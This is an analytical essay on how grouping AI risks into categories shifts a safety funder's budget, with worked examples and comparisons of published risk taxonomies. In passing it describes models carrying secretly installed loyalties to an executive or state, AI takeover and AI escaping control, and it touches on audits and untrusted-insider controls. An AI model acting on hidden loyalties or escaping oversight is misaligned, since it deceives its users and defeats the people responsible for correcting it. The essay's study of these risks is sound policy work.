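# How the choice of AI risk categories changes the division of a safety budget

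## What it means for a budget to depend on its categories

A budget depends on its categories when regrouping the risks on a funder's list changes how much money one of them receives, even though nobody has learned anything new about that risk. This can happen whenever people sort risks into a few categories and then divide the money by category. *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) points out that any practical ranking has to group risks into a manageable number of categories. It adds that choosing those categories involves value judgments that can change the ranking.

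The usual categories in AI safety include misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that those responsible for it did not intend), misuse (people deliberately using AI to cause harm) and power concentration (a small group of people gaining extreme and unaccountable power through AI). *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 update from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. Moving a tenth of a budget that size from one category to another would shift more than $100 million. Trade-offs remain despite this growth, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

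### Worldview diversification and its list

The word "worldview" in that letter goes back to *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Karnofsky used the word for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favor a certain kind of giving. His clearest example compared chickens and people. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that its top charity, which fights malaria, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. A donor who values a year of a chicken's life as highly as a year of a human's would conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while a donor who thinks chickens do not suffer in a morally relevant way would conclude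 that the campaigns do no good.

Karnofsky doubted that a single calculation could settle such questions, and he described a different policy, worldview diversification, which means "putting significant resources behind each worldview that we find highly plausible". He considered the objection that a foundation cannot go bankrupt by failing to do good, so it has less reason than an investor to hedge and should put everything behind its best guess. He replied that diversifying makes sense when a funder is deeply uncertain about which worldview is most reasonable and returns diminish steeply within each. As a rough figure, he supposed that ten times the money in one cause would accomplish only about twice as much.

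Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and a budget of ten equal portions. One portion does 1 unit of good if spent on an ordinary worldview and 5 if spent on the best one. Spending all ten portions on the best worldview does twice as much good as spending one there, or 5 × 2 = 10 units, while spending one portion on each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units.

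Karnofsky also argued from fairness. If people with different values bargained before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that the rich one should fund everybody's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his figures, the rich party would achieve about half as much as they otherwise could, and the others would be far better off. A funder with staff in many causes can also change course when its best guess changes. He did not think any of this applied to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to someone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

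Each of these arguments starts from a list. The calculation above has ten worldviews because Karnofsky supposed ten. If someone had described the favored worldview as two, an even spread over the eleven entries would have raised its share of the money from 10 percent to 2/11, or about 18 percent. Karnofsky was not proposing an even spread, and he wrote that the "how" of diversification still needed working out. But his essay covers only how to divide money among causes that a funder has already identified, so it leaves open where the list comes from and how changing it should affect the division.

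The list has changed. In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. A shorter version from Good Ventures, the foundation that is its largest funding partner, is titled *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* and describes each bucket as a different person with different values. Open Philanthropy derived the worldviews from two questions: whether the long-term future should dominate the assessment of grants, and whether animals carry significant moral weight. Two answers to each question make four worldviews. A single metric served both long-termist worldviews, so Open Philanthropy judged that they had nearly the same practical implications and ended up with three.

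With equal buckets, that merger would have cut the long-termist share from a half to a third. Open Philanthropy described equal buckets as the simplest version of the approach but called them "blunt and unprincipled". It wanted to account for how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and possible deals between worldviews. It expected long-termist giving to receive at least half of the capital, so the merger need not have moved any money.

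By late 2025 the list had changed again. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer that reuses the title of Karnofsky's essay, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Scientific progress is now a worldview, whereas in 2018 scientific research was a separate allocation that Open Philanthropy justified on practical grounds. Equal shares would give catastrophic risk a quarter of the budget. The explainer describes the four as "of course not exhaustive" and says the funder follows no precise formula but considers how credible it finds each worldview overall. Outsiders have also questioned the list. *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (EA stands for "effective altruism"), a 2024 essay, supports diversification but holds that the list at the time did a poor job of justifying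 substantial support for global health charities.

A funder unsure which AI risk is greatest can apply the same reasoning within its AI budget and spread the money over several kinds of risk. In its letter, Coefficient Giving describes a diversified approach only loosely, as spreading bets across many possible futures, and doesn't claim to divide its AI budget equally among kinds of risk. But anyone who wants to spread money over kinds of AI risk has to define those kinds.

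### Scenarios, categories and carvings

Engineers met a version of this problem when they tried to define risk for nuclear reactors. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a table in which each line gives a scenario, its probability and its damage. They noted that these scenarios were "really categories of scenarios", because an entry such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage.

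A *scenario* is a specific way AI could cause great harm, described in enough detail that none of the taxonomies being compared divides it further. A *category* is a group of scenarios that shares one label and one budget line. A *carving* is one complete way of sorting the scenarios into categories, with every scenario in exactly one of them. (Kaplan and Garrick also wanted categories to be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears twice.) *Splitting* a category in two, *merging* two categories into one, or *reassigning* a scenario to a different category turns one carving into another.

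A scenario's *weight* is a number for how much it counts, such as its probability times its harm, and a category's weight is the sum of the weights of the scenarios in it. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times harm, because that equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent small accident. For example, a 1 percent chance of a million deaths gets the same weight as a certainty of ten thousand deaths. A funder dividing money by formula still needs a single number for each budget line, even though that number hides this difference. An *allocation rule* is a procedure that turns categories and their weights into shares of a budget.

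### A $100 million example

Suppose a fund has $100 million and faces five scenarios. The weights are made up, not estimated, and were chosen to add up to 100 and keep the arithmetic easy.

- AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans: weight 40.
- Secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition that someone deliberately puts into an AI system to advance one actor's interests: weight 15.
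- Gradual disempowerment, in which humanity loses influence step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, politics and culture, without a sudden takeover: weight 15.
- An open power grab, in which a small group uses obedient AI to take control: weight 10.
- Mass-harm misuse, such as an attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design: weight 20.

Specialists disagree about where secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment belong, and the fund's staff have drafted three carvings, or ways of grouping the risks. Carving A puts takeover, secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment under misalignment, which gives misalignment a weight of 70, misuse 20 and power concentration 10. Carving B moves secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment to power concentration, which changes the weights to 40 for misalignment, 20 for misuse and 40 for power concentration. Carving C keeps secret loyalty under power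 concentration but gives gradual disempowerment its own category, so misalignment has a weight of 40, misuse 20, power concentration 25 and gradual disempowerment 15.

The fund divides its money equally between categories, and within each category it divides by weight. If *B* is the budget, *k* the number of categories, *w* the weight of a scenario and *W* the total weight of the category around it, then

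money for the scenario = (*B* / *k*) × (*w* / *W*).

Under carving A each category gets $33.3 million, and takeover gets 40/70 of the misalignment money, or $19.0 million. The same calculation for every scenario gives these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Scenario | Weight | Carving A | Carving B | Carving C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 40 | 19.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Secret loyalty | 15 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
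| Gradual disempowerment | 15 | 7.1 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| Open power grab | 10 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| Mass-harm misuse | 20 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

Work on gradual disempowerment receives three and a half times as much under carving C as under carving A, although its weight is always 15. Under C, it receives as much as takeover, whose weight is more than twice as large. The open power grab has the smallest weight of the five, yet under carving A it receives $33.3 million, compared with $19.0 million for takeover, which is seven times as much per point of weight.

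In the formula, a scenario's money depends on its own weight and on *k* and *W*, which change with how the scenarios are grouped. Between A and B the number of categories stays at three, but takeover gains $14.3 million because it no longer shares a budget line with other scenarios. Between B and C the staff split the power concentration category. Takeover and misuse each lose $8.3 million, although their own categories are unchanged, and the three scenarios that made up power concentration rise from a combined $33.3 million to $50 million. A program officer who wanted more money for gradual disempowerment could get it by persuading the staff to change the categories, without any new evidence about the risk.

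### Label shares and the money that reaches a scenario

A category's budget can change without changing how much money any project receives. Suppose the fund dropped its rule and gave each scenario its weight in millions of dollars, so that takeover received $40 million, secret loyalty $15 million and so on. The misalignment line would then read $70 million under carving A and $40 million under carving B. A journalist comparing the two might report a cut of $30 million, but every project would receive the same amount under both carvings. The totals differ because the misalignment category covers different scenarios in each carving, which is harmless as long as readers know what it covers.

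With the equal split, by contrast, misalignment, misuse and power concentration each receive $33.3 million under both carvings. Yet switching from carving A to carving B gives takeover work $14.3 million more and work on the open power grab $25 million less. Category totals therefore don't reliably show whether the funding for particular kinds of work has changed.

The useful test therefore compares the amounts that scenarios receive and ignores category labels. An allocation rule is *carving-invariant* if, for any budget and any set of scenario weights, each scenario receives the same amount under every carving of the same scenarios. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule is not carving-invariant, and the table above contains several for the equal split.

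The definition holds the budget, the scenarios and their weights fixed, so it does not rule out moving money for good reasons. If staff give gradual disempowerment its own heading, study it more closely as a result and decide that its weight should be 25, the funder should change the allocation to match. A new heading can also create opportunities. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time staff member on each cause, and a specialist hired to run a new budget line may well find grants that nobody would otherwise have found. A funder can defend moving money in response to new evidence or opportunities, but in the example the money moves without either.

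Holding the scenarios fixed is a big assumption, since people draw up that list too. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, accepted that different methods of identifying scenarios can yield different sets for the same problem. They considered this awkward for the definition of risk but not a problem in practice, and they redefined each list as an approximation to a "true" set that belongs to the problem itself. For a funder, it can be a practical problem. A rule that divides $100 million equally among five scenarios, ignoring categories, is carving-invariant and gives each scenario $20 million. But if someone splits takeover into a fast version and a slow version, each of the six scenarios gets $16.7 million, and the total for takeover rises from $20 million to $33.3 million.

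Work on probability suggests that it would be too strict to require the same answer under every possible redescription of a problem. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller ask how likely an object is to be colorful when we know nothing about it. If "colorful" is the only property in the description, a standard method (maximum entropy, which here treats all the possibilities as equally likely) gives 1/2. If the description instead lists red, blue and green, and "colorful" means having at least one of them, the same method gives 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations has no color. Halpern and Koller prove that a procedure which avoids all such dependence, and which also ignores irrelevant information, can conclude essentially nothing beyond what its premises strictly imply. They compromise by requiring the same answer only under a restricted class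 of redescriptions. Their theorems concern inference, not budgets, but carving-invariance is similarly restricted. It covers every regrouping of an agreed list of scenarios and leaves the funder responsible for the list.

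## Drawing up the categories and placing the disputed cases

A funder can take its categories of AI risk from the dozens of lists that researchers have already published. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched systematically for such lists, and by March 2025 they had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 of them. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, now covers more than 1,700 risks from 74 lists. Picking one list still leaves questions open, because the lists conflict. Two lists may both include "privacy" with different meanings. On average, a list covered only 8 of the 24 kinds of risk that Slattery and colleagues distinguished, and none covered all 24.

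Much of the disagreement arises because authors classify risks by different criteria. Some use who intends the harm, while others use its cause, the area of life it affects, or how the world ends up. For most scenarios, the choice of criterion hardly matters. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen, for example, is misuse on almost any list. The choice matters a great deal for secret loyalty and gradual disempowerment, the two scenarios whose reassignment changed the division of the budget in the $100 million example.

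### Sorting by intent and by remedy

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs a wide range of non-physical tasks as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults. They describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
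- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system's outputs lead directly to harm, but the system did not know that they would.
- Structural risks: harm arises from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" is broader here than in ordinary speech. It covers any harmful output that the system produces for "intrinsic reasons" its designers would not endorse. These reasons are factors in the system or its training, including ones the system could not put into words.

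Shah and colleagues divided the areas by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because they wanted to group paths to harm that similar measures can address. Against misuse, a developer protects the model from theft, limits who can use its dangerous capabilities and trains it to refuse harmful requests. Against misalignment, the developer improves human oversight of training and then treats the finished model as an untrusted insider. This suggests testing any proposed boundary by asking whether people would take different measures against the risks on either side of it. The test suits a funder because grants pay for such measures.

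Misuse and misalignment are worth keeping as separate categories. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI system that faithfully does what people want will also do so for people who want to cause great harm. They think alignment methods could in principle avoid this side effect, and they recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance to limit misuse. If they are right, a fund that merged the two categories could spend the combined allocation entirely on work that reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk of misuse.

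Structural risks do worse on the same test because they don't share a remedy. Shah and colleagues write that each one often needs "a bespoke approach". Their examples range from AI companions that draw people away from real relationships to dictatorships that AI surveillance makes permanent. The category groups risks that a developer cannot easily fix, which is why they leave it out of the plan. A foundation that can pay for legal research or election reform has other remedies, so it could apply the same test and arrive at different categories. Some remedies also apply to more than one category. DeepMind's plans for misuse and misalignment both include monitoring and access controls.

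Shah and colleagues say their scheme is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and leave gaps. If a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, they would apply the measures for both areas. This is sensible for planning research, but a budget that assigns each scenario to exactly one line needs a rule for such mixed cases, which Shah and colleagues had no reason to supply.

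Their treatment of "loss of control" shows how much sorting risks by remedy can differ from sorting them by result. The first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, discussed loss of control as a single risk with three forms. Shah and colleagues put each form in a different category. If somebody deliberately causes an AI system to escape control, they call it misuse, because they expect the defenses to resemble those against terrorists. If the system escapes without anyone intending it, they call it misalignment. If people passively let control slip away, they call it a structural risk, which is where they place gradual disempowerment.

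### Sorting by cause, by domain and by outcome

Slattery and colleagues hoped to combine the existing lists into one classification. They took the published scheme that best fitted their material, sorted the risks into it and revised it whenever a risk didn't fit. But they found that they couldn't combine broad causes, such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", with narrower entries, such as "Noisy Training Data", because the broad causes had no counterpart among the narrower entries. So they built two systems and applied both to every risk.

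The causal system classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The domain system sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Of the risks in the database, 34 percent were intentional and 35 percent unintentional, while for the other 31 percent the original document did not make the intention clear. A funder who sorted risks only by intent would have trouble placing nearly a third of the entries.

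The database's percentages also do not measure how serious the risks are, because they depend on how finely earlier authors divided each danger. The domain for AI safety failures and limitations holds 26 percent of the entries and misinformation holds 4 percent, but an author who divides one danger into three adds three entries instead of one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides risks into three categories with eight headings. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on labor markets and human autonomy. The categories use different criteria, with the first based on a person's intent, the second on a system's failure and the third on scale. Power concentration is not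 one of the eight headings, so a fund that adopted the list unchanged would have no budget line with that name.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in a footnote that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic" in a different sense. The Report uses the word for harm that follows from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society, while the Act uses it for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which could include one model's contribution to a bioweapon. Two funders using different definitions could therefore each spend a third of their money on "systemic risk" and have few grants in common.

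80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, lists power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics among its "core problems", and gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse among its "emerging priorities". It sorts largely by outcome, such as extreme power concentration, but "power-seeking AI systems" describes a cause of catastrophe. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen fits both engineered pandemics, where 80,000 Hours mentions AI and biological weapons, and catastrophic AI misuse, which it describes as malicious actors creating catastrophically dangerous weapons.

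This list has undergone the kinds of changes imagined in the $100 million example. From 2016, 80,000 Hours ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" first, and its article on the subject mainly concerned AI with goals at odds with human interests. In its 2025 *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, the organization added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, replacing an older entry on stable totalitarianism, and made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict. It said it added power grabs because more issues had come into view as AI advanced, which is a change of belief about the world, but it merged the nuclear entry to make the page cleaner. Although the list directs careers rather than grants, a funder who split money equally among its entries would have cut the nuclear share because of that merger.

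### Secret loyalty and the word "developer"

The definition of secret loyalty is unsettled. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 summary by Kwon and colleagues of their paper, applies the term only if somebody "intentionally caused" the model to favor a particular actor and, while the model is in normal use, nobody tells the people who run it, audit it, use it or are otherwise affected by it. The actor, which they call the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive. The abstract of the paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, does not require intention. It defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure.

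The difference affects how to classify Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that it looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior and said it was an unintended result of the model's information about its own origins. If that explanation is correct, Grok 4 fits the abstract's wording but not the summary's.

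Whether somebody put the disposition into the model is a separate question from whether the disposition is loyalty to a particular actor. For example, an extremist might deliberately insert an ideology that isn't loyalty to anyone, and training might produce loyalty to a company's chief executive that nobody intended.

A model might secretly favor one person because a rogue employee at an AI company installed a loyalty to himself, because the chief executive ordered the staff to install a loyalty to her, or because training produced a loyalty to the chief executive by accident. Under the published wording, these three cases fall into different categories.

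Shah and colleagues define misuse by what a "user" does, and they count modifying a system as using it. The employee's act is therefore misuse if a member of staff can be a user. The model he produces is also misaligned, because it works against the developer's intent for reasons its designers would not endorse. The accidental loyalty is only misalignment.

The chief executive's order is harder to place because "developer" can mean two things. If the developer's intent is whatever the chief executive wants, the model is doing what the developer intended, and the case is neither misuse nor misalignment. It isn't a mistake, because she meant it to happen, and it isn't structural, because a change in one person's behavior would have prevented it. A chief executive who makes a company's AI secretly loyal to herself then falls outside all four areas. If "the developer" means the company as an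 institution, with a board and published policies, she is another insider working against it, and the case falls under misuse and misalignment.

This gap is awkward because the research organization Forethought judges, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk, though it accepts that officials or foreign adversaries might also introduce secret loyalties.

The MIT domain system separates the employee from the chief executive by a different word, "vulnerabilities". The employee fits the subdomain for security vulnerabilities that people exploit to manipulate a system, including weaknesses in the tools used to build it. The chief executive has no need to exploit a vulnerability, so her case fits better under power centralization, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative associates with groups that have "access to or ownership of powerful AI systems". The case of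 accidental loyalty belongs with AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.

That last subdomain could arguably hold all three. Its description refers to conflict with the goals of "designers or users", so a loyalty that serves the designer but works against the users still qualifies, although it would not under DeepMind's wording. The phrase "its own goals" in the heading counts against this placement, because a loyal model has adopted someone else's goals.

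The causal system puts the employee and the chief executive in the same category because in both cases a human acts intentionally before deployment. Whether the accidental loyalty counts as intentional depends on whose goal is used. The outcome is unexpected, and therefore unintentional, given the developer's goal, but it is expected given the model's goal of helping its principal.

Under the 2026 Report's categories, both deliberate versions are malicious use. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a legal blog's summary, describes that category as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm, with no condition about the developer. It describes malfunctions as AI systems failing or operating outside intended parameters, which fits the accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control" for systems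 "outside of anyone's control", so the accident also belongs there only if nobody controls the model. A model that takes orders from its principal is under somebody's control, however improperly, but one that serves the principal's interests by its own judgment, without taking orders, may not be.

80,000 Hours placed secret loyalties under power grabs in its 2025 update and described systems "trained to advance the interests of their true controllers". That covers the cases of the employee and the chief executive. The accidental case fits the heading, extreme power concentration, which covers any route by which one person ends up with extreme power. But the description under that heading refers to "people's efforts to seize and hold power", and nobody made such an effort in the accidental case. Going by the description, it belongs under power-seeking AI.

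Some of these boundaries separate cases that need different remedies. A company can stop a rogue employee by restricting access and requiring a second person to approve changes, but a chief executive may be able to waive such rules. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* accordingly recommends strict controls on the training process "including for executives", and evaluation tools that come from outside the systems under evaluation. A funder would support internal security and outside oversight through different grants to different organizations, so it has good reason to put the two cases in separate categories.

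Whether a loyalty is deliberate or accidental matters much more for prevention than for detection. Access controls and the threat of prosecution can stop a person, but not a training process that goes wrong by itself. An auditor can check whether a finished model favors any of a limited number of plausible principals, even without knowing how the loyalty arose. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues contrast secret loyalties with emergent misalignment and argue that a specific principal gives defenders something definite to look for. A fund that mainly pays for audits could therefore keep accidental and deliberate loyalties on one budget line, while a fund that mainly pays for security at AI companies should separate them.

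### Gradual disempowerment and the word "alignment"

Gradual disempowerment may have no culprit. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, an influence that is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, wages and other payments for labor have stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent.

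If AI replaces people in most of these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue. An automated army has no soldiers who might refuse an order. Where an economy or a state already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

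The systems also affect one another. If citizens lose their wages and come to live on state payments, they become more dependent on a state that needs them less. Eventually, humanity can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may go extinct as a result.

Gradual disempowerment does not require an AI system that seeks power. Companies and governments hand over tasks to AI because their competitors do, and this can continue while "each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Kulveit and colleagues still use the word "misaligned" throughout, because they apply "alignment" to economies and states as well as to AI systems. They therefore treat gradual disempowerment as a misalignment of society, though it need not involve misalignment in the narrower sense, which concerns only the goals of AI systems.

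Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. He argued that people would lose their wages but not their capital. Investors could have AI manage their money, governments could tax AI systems' earnings, and competition might push AI wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the AIs little to save. Most people could still lose out badly because few own much capital, but that would be a case of power concentrating among humans.

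Davidson made the same argument about the state. Ordinary citizens may lose their leverage, but he doubted that the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost control themselves, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He thought there were coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though technical alignment is solved, but guessed that they were ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He considered gradual disempowerment a useful way to think about those two risks, but not an important risk in its own right.

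Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side. He imagined about 20 frontier AI companies, hundreds of firms adapting their models, and customers who prefer flattery to the truth. People adopt ideologies that excuse handing more and more control to AI, and those who object become a shrinking minority. The AI systems in this story don't seek power, but they spend most of what they control on things of no value to humans. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

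In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that the debate needed a clearer definition of "misalignment". He held that gradual disempowerment can happen with aligned AI if "aligned" means that a system does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants without egregious errors. He agreed that it cannot happen if "aligned" means something as demanding as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He also doubted that formal ownership secures real influence. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say in how to spend it but now has almost none. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their powers gradually and peacefully, since one was executed and another deposed.

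One of the paper's co-authors described another route, in which a leader knowingly accepts a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards. Rivals might then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. The co-author insisted that this scenario involves no misalignment, but Davidson thought it does, because the leader could have handed over to an AI that represented human interests.

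Part of this dispute is therefore about naming. Davidson welcomed Kulveit's clarification but still disagreed. If AI were aligned in the modest sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. The rest is a factual disagreement about whether people who hold wealth and office can keep real control once AI does nearly all the work.

A two-by-two grid separates the issues. The columns show whether AI systems or a small group of humans end up with power, and the rows show whether somebody sought that power or it built up without anyone trying.

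| | AI systems end up with power | A few humans end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody seeks power | AI takeover | Power grab, including through secret loyalty |
| Nobody seeks power | Gradual disempowerment of everyone | Gradual disempowerment of all but an elite |

Real events would probably fall into more than one cell, and both divisions are matters of degree. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the bottom row. Davidson sorts mainly by column, so he puts the bottom right cell under power concentration and expects the bottom left to be nearly empty unless AI is misaligned. But "power concentration" would not cover a case in which influence passed to an enormous number of AI systems, none of them dominant, because humans would have lost power without it being concentrated anywhere.

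In its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, 80,000 Hours treats the risk separately because it could occur even if people succeed in preventing AI systems from scheming or seeking power. It also admits that the risk is hard to disentangle from power-seeking AI, that the best interventions are unclear and that more research is the most likely way to help. These uncertainties make "Emerging priorities" a suitable category for the risk.

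The test of remedies gives some support to a separate entry. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence humans retain, limiting the influence that AI accumulates, strengthening human control over institutions and studying how to align whole societies. 80,000 Hours lists progressive taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic processes among the specific measures. DeepMind's program against misalignment includes no such measures, and efforts to catch conspirators would not help if nobody is conspiring. This holds even if Davidson is right that an elite would keep its power, since he accepts that the mechanism would differ greatly from a coup.

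Only one of his arguments would justify merging the categories. If AI systems are aligned well enough to help, millions of them could work on improving alignment while the slow process unfolds, which might remove the danger. Alignment research would then be the main remedy for gradual disempowerment too. His other practical argument, that a slow risk leaves time to respond later, is a reason to spend less on it now but doesn't affect which category it belongs to.

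### The scenarios side by side

The table places each scenario according to the published wording of each scheme. A few placements come directly from the schemes, such as DeepMind's classification of gradual disempowerment as a structural risk. The others come from applying the schemes' definitions.

| Scenario | Shah and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues, by domain | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 80,000 Hours |
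|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals | Malfunctions | Power-seeking AI systems |
| Secret loyalty, installed by a rogue employee | Misuse and misalignment | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Malicious use | Extreme power concentration |
| Secret loyalty, ordered by the chief executive | None, or misuse and misalignment | Power centralization | Malicious use | Extreme power concentration |
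| Accidental loyalty | Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals | Malfunctions | Power-seeking AI systems or extreme power concentration |
| Gradual disempowerment | Structural risks | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Systemic risks | Gradual disempowerment |
| Open power grab | Misuse, or none if the developer does it | Power centralization | Malicious use | Extreme power concentration |
| Mass-harm misuse | Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malicious use | Engineered pandemics or catastrophic AI misuse |

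A funder comparing two lists can't tell from the labels alone which differences are harmless. The row for AI takeover has four labels for the same event, so the lists differ there only in naming. "Structural" and "systemic" are near-synonyms when applied to gradual disempowerment. "Misuse" and "malicious use" are interchangeable for a pathogen attack, but they differ when the wrongdoer runs the company developing the AI, because DeepMind's definition of misuse requires the harm to be against the developer's intent and the Report's malicious use category does not.

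The double entry for mass-harm misuse reflects a real choice between remedies. Better disease surveillance helps against any engineered pathogen, while safeguards on AI models help only if AI helped design it. The MIT placement of gradual disempowerment, by contrast, follows from a single phrase about humans "delegating key decisions to AI systems". It puts the scenario under human-computer interaction, next to overreliance on chatbots, so a fund organized by domain might assign it to a program officer who works on product design. The scenario also overlaps with the subdomains for competitive dynamics and the devaluation of human effort, which belong to another domain.

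Open power grabs are the least settled of the apparently simple cases. A chief executive could seize power with an AI that is openly obedient or with one that is secretly loyal. The actor and the outcome are the same, so a list sorted by outcome puts the two cases together. But an audit for hidden dispositions would find nothing in the openly obedient AI, so a list sorted by remedy might separate them.

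The comparison changes the $100 million fund's list of scenarios as well as its headings. The staff must split secret loyalty into two scenarios and divide its weight of 15 between them, because both DeepMind's wording and the MIT domains can separate the employee from the chief executive. Neither scenario covers accidental loyalty, since the fund's definition includes only dispositions that someone put there deliberately. The staff must either add accidental loyalty as its own scenario or decide that AI takeover already includes it.

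## Putting weights on the categories

The $100 million example uses made-up weights. A real fund has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate weights, so it has to rely on people's judgment. It might ask staff or outside experts to divide 100 points among the categories. Psychologists have found that the answers often depend on how the list is divided, an effect they call *partition dependence*. People tend to start near an even split across the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they believe about each one. Splitting one category into two therefore usually increases the total points it gets.

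*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reviewed evidence for the same tendency in judgments of probability and importance, and in how managers divide money among projects and divisions. The tendency could therefore affect a fund when staff estimate how likely each kind of catastrophe is, when they judge how much each one matters, and when they divide the budget. If the weights are distorted, the budget will be too, even if it is divided strictly in proportion to them.

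### The financial-aid experiments

In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) asked graduate students to divide a university's financial aid among six brackets of family income. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for higher incomes. The other group saw one bracket for incomes up to $75,000 and five for higher incomes. The researchers told both groups that the brackets were arbitrary. The first group gave 95.9 percent of the aid to families earning $75,000 or less, while the second group gave them 47.7 percent.

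Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University, most of them undergraduates. They thought the effect might be weaker there. People with strong preferences sometimes rely less on the list, and Wesleyan students had been arguing about financial aid since 2013, when the university stopped admitting applicants without regard to need. But the results were almost the same as the original ones. These are the average percentages:

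| Brackets mostly below $75,000 | Aid (%) | Brackets mostly above $75,000 | Aid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | 32.6 | Up to $75,000 | 49.4 |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 22.6 | $75,000 to $85,000 | 22.5 |
| $30,000 to $45,000 | 17.5 | $85,000 to $100,000 | 13.7 |
| $45,000 to $60,000 | 13.2 | $100,000 to $120,000 | 7.5 |
| $60,000 to $75,000 | 8.8 | $120,000 to $145,000 | 4.7 |
| Over $75,000 | 5.3 | Over $145,000 | 2.2 |

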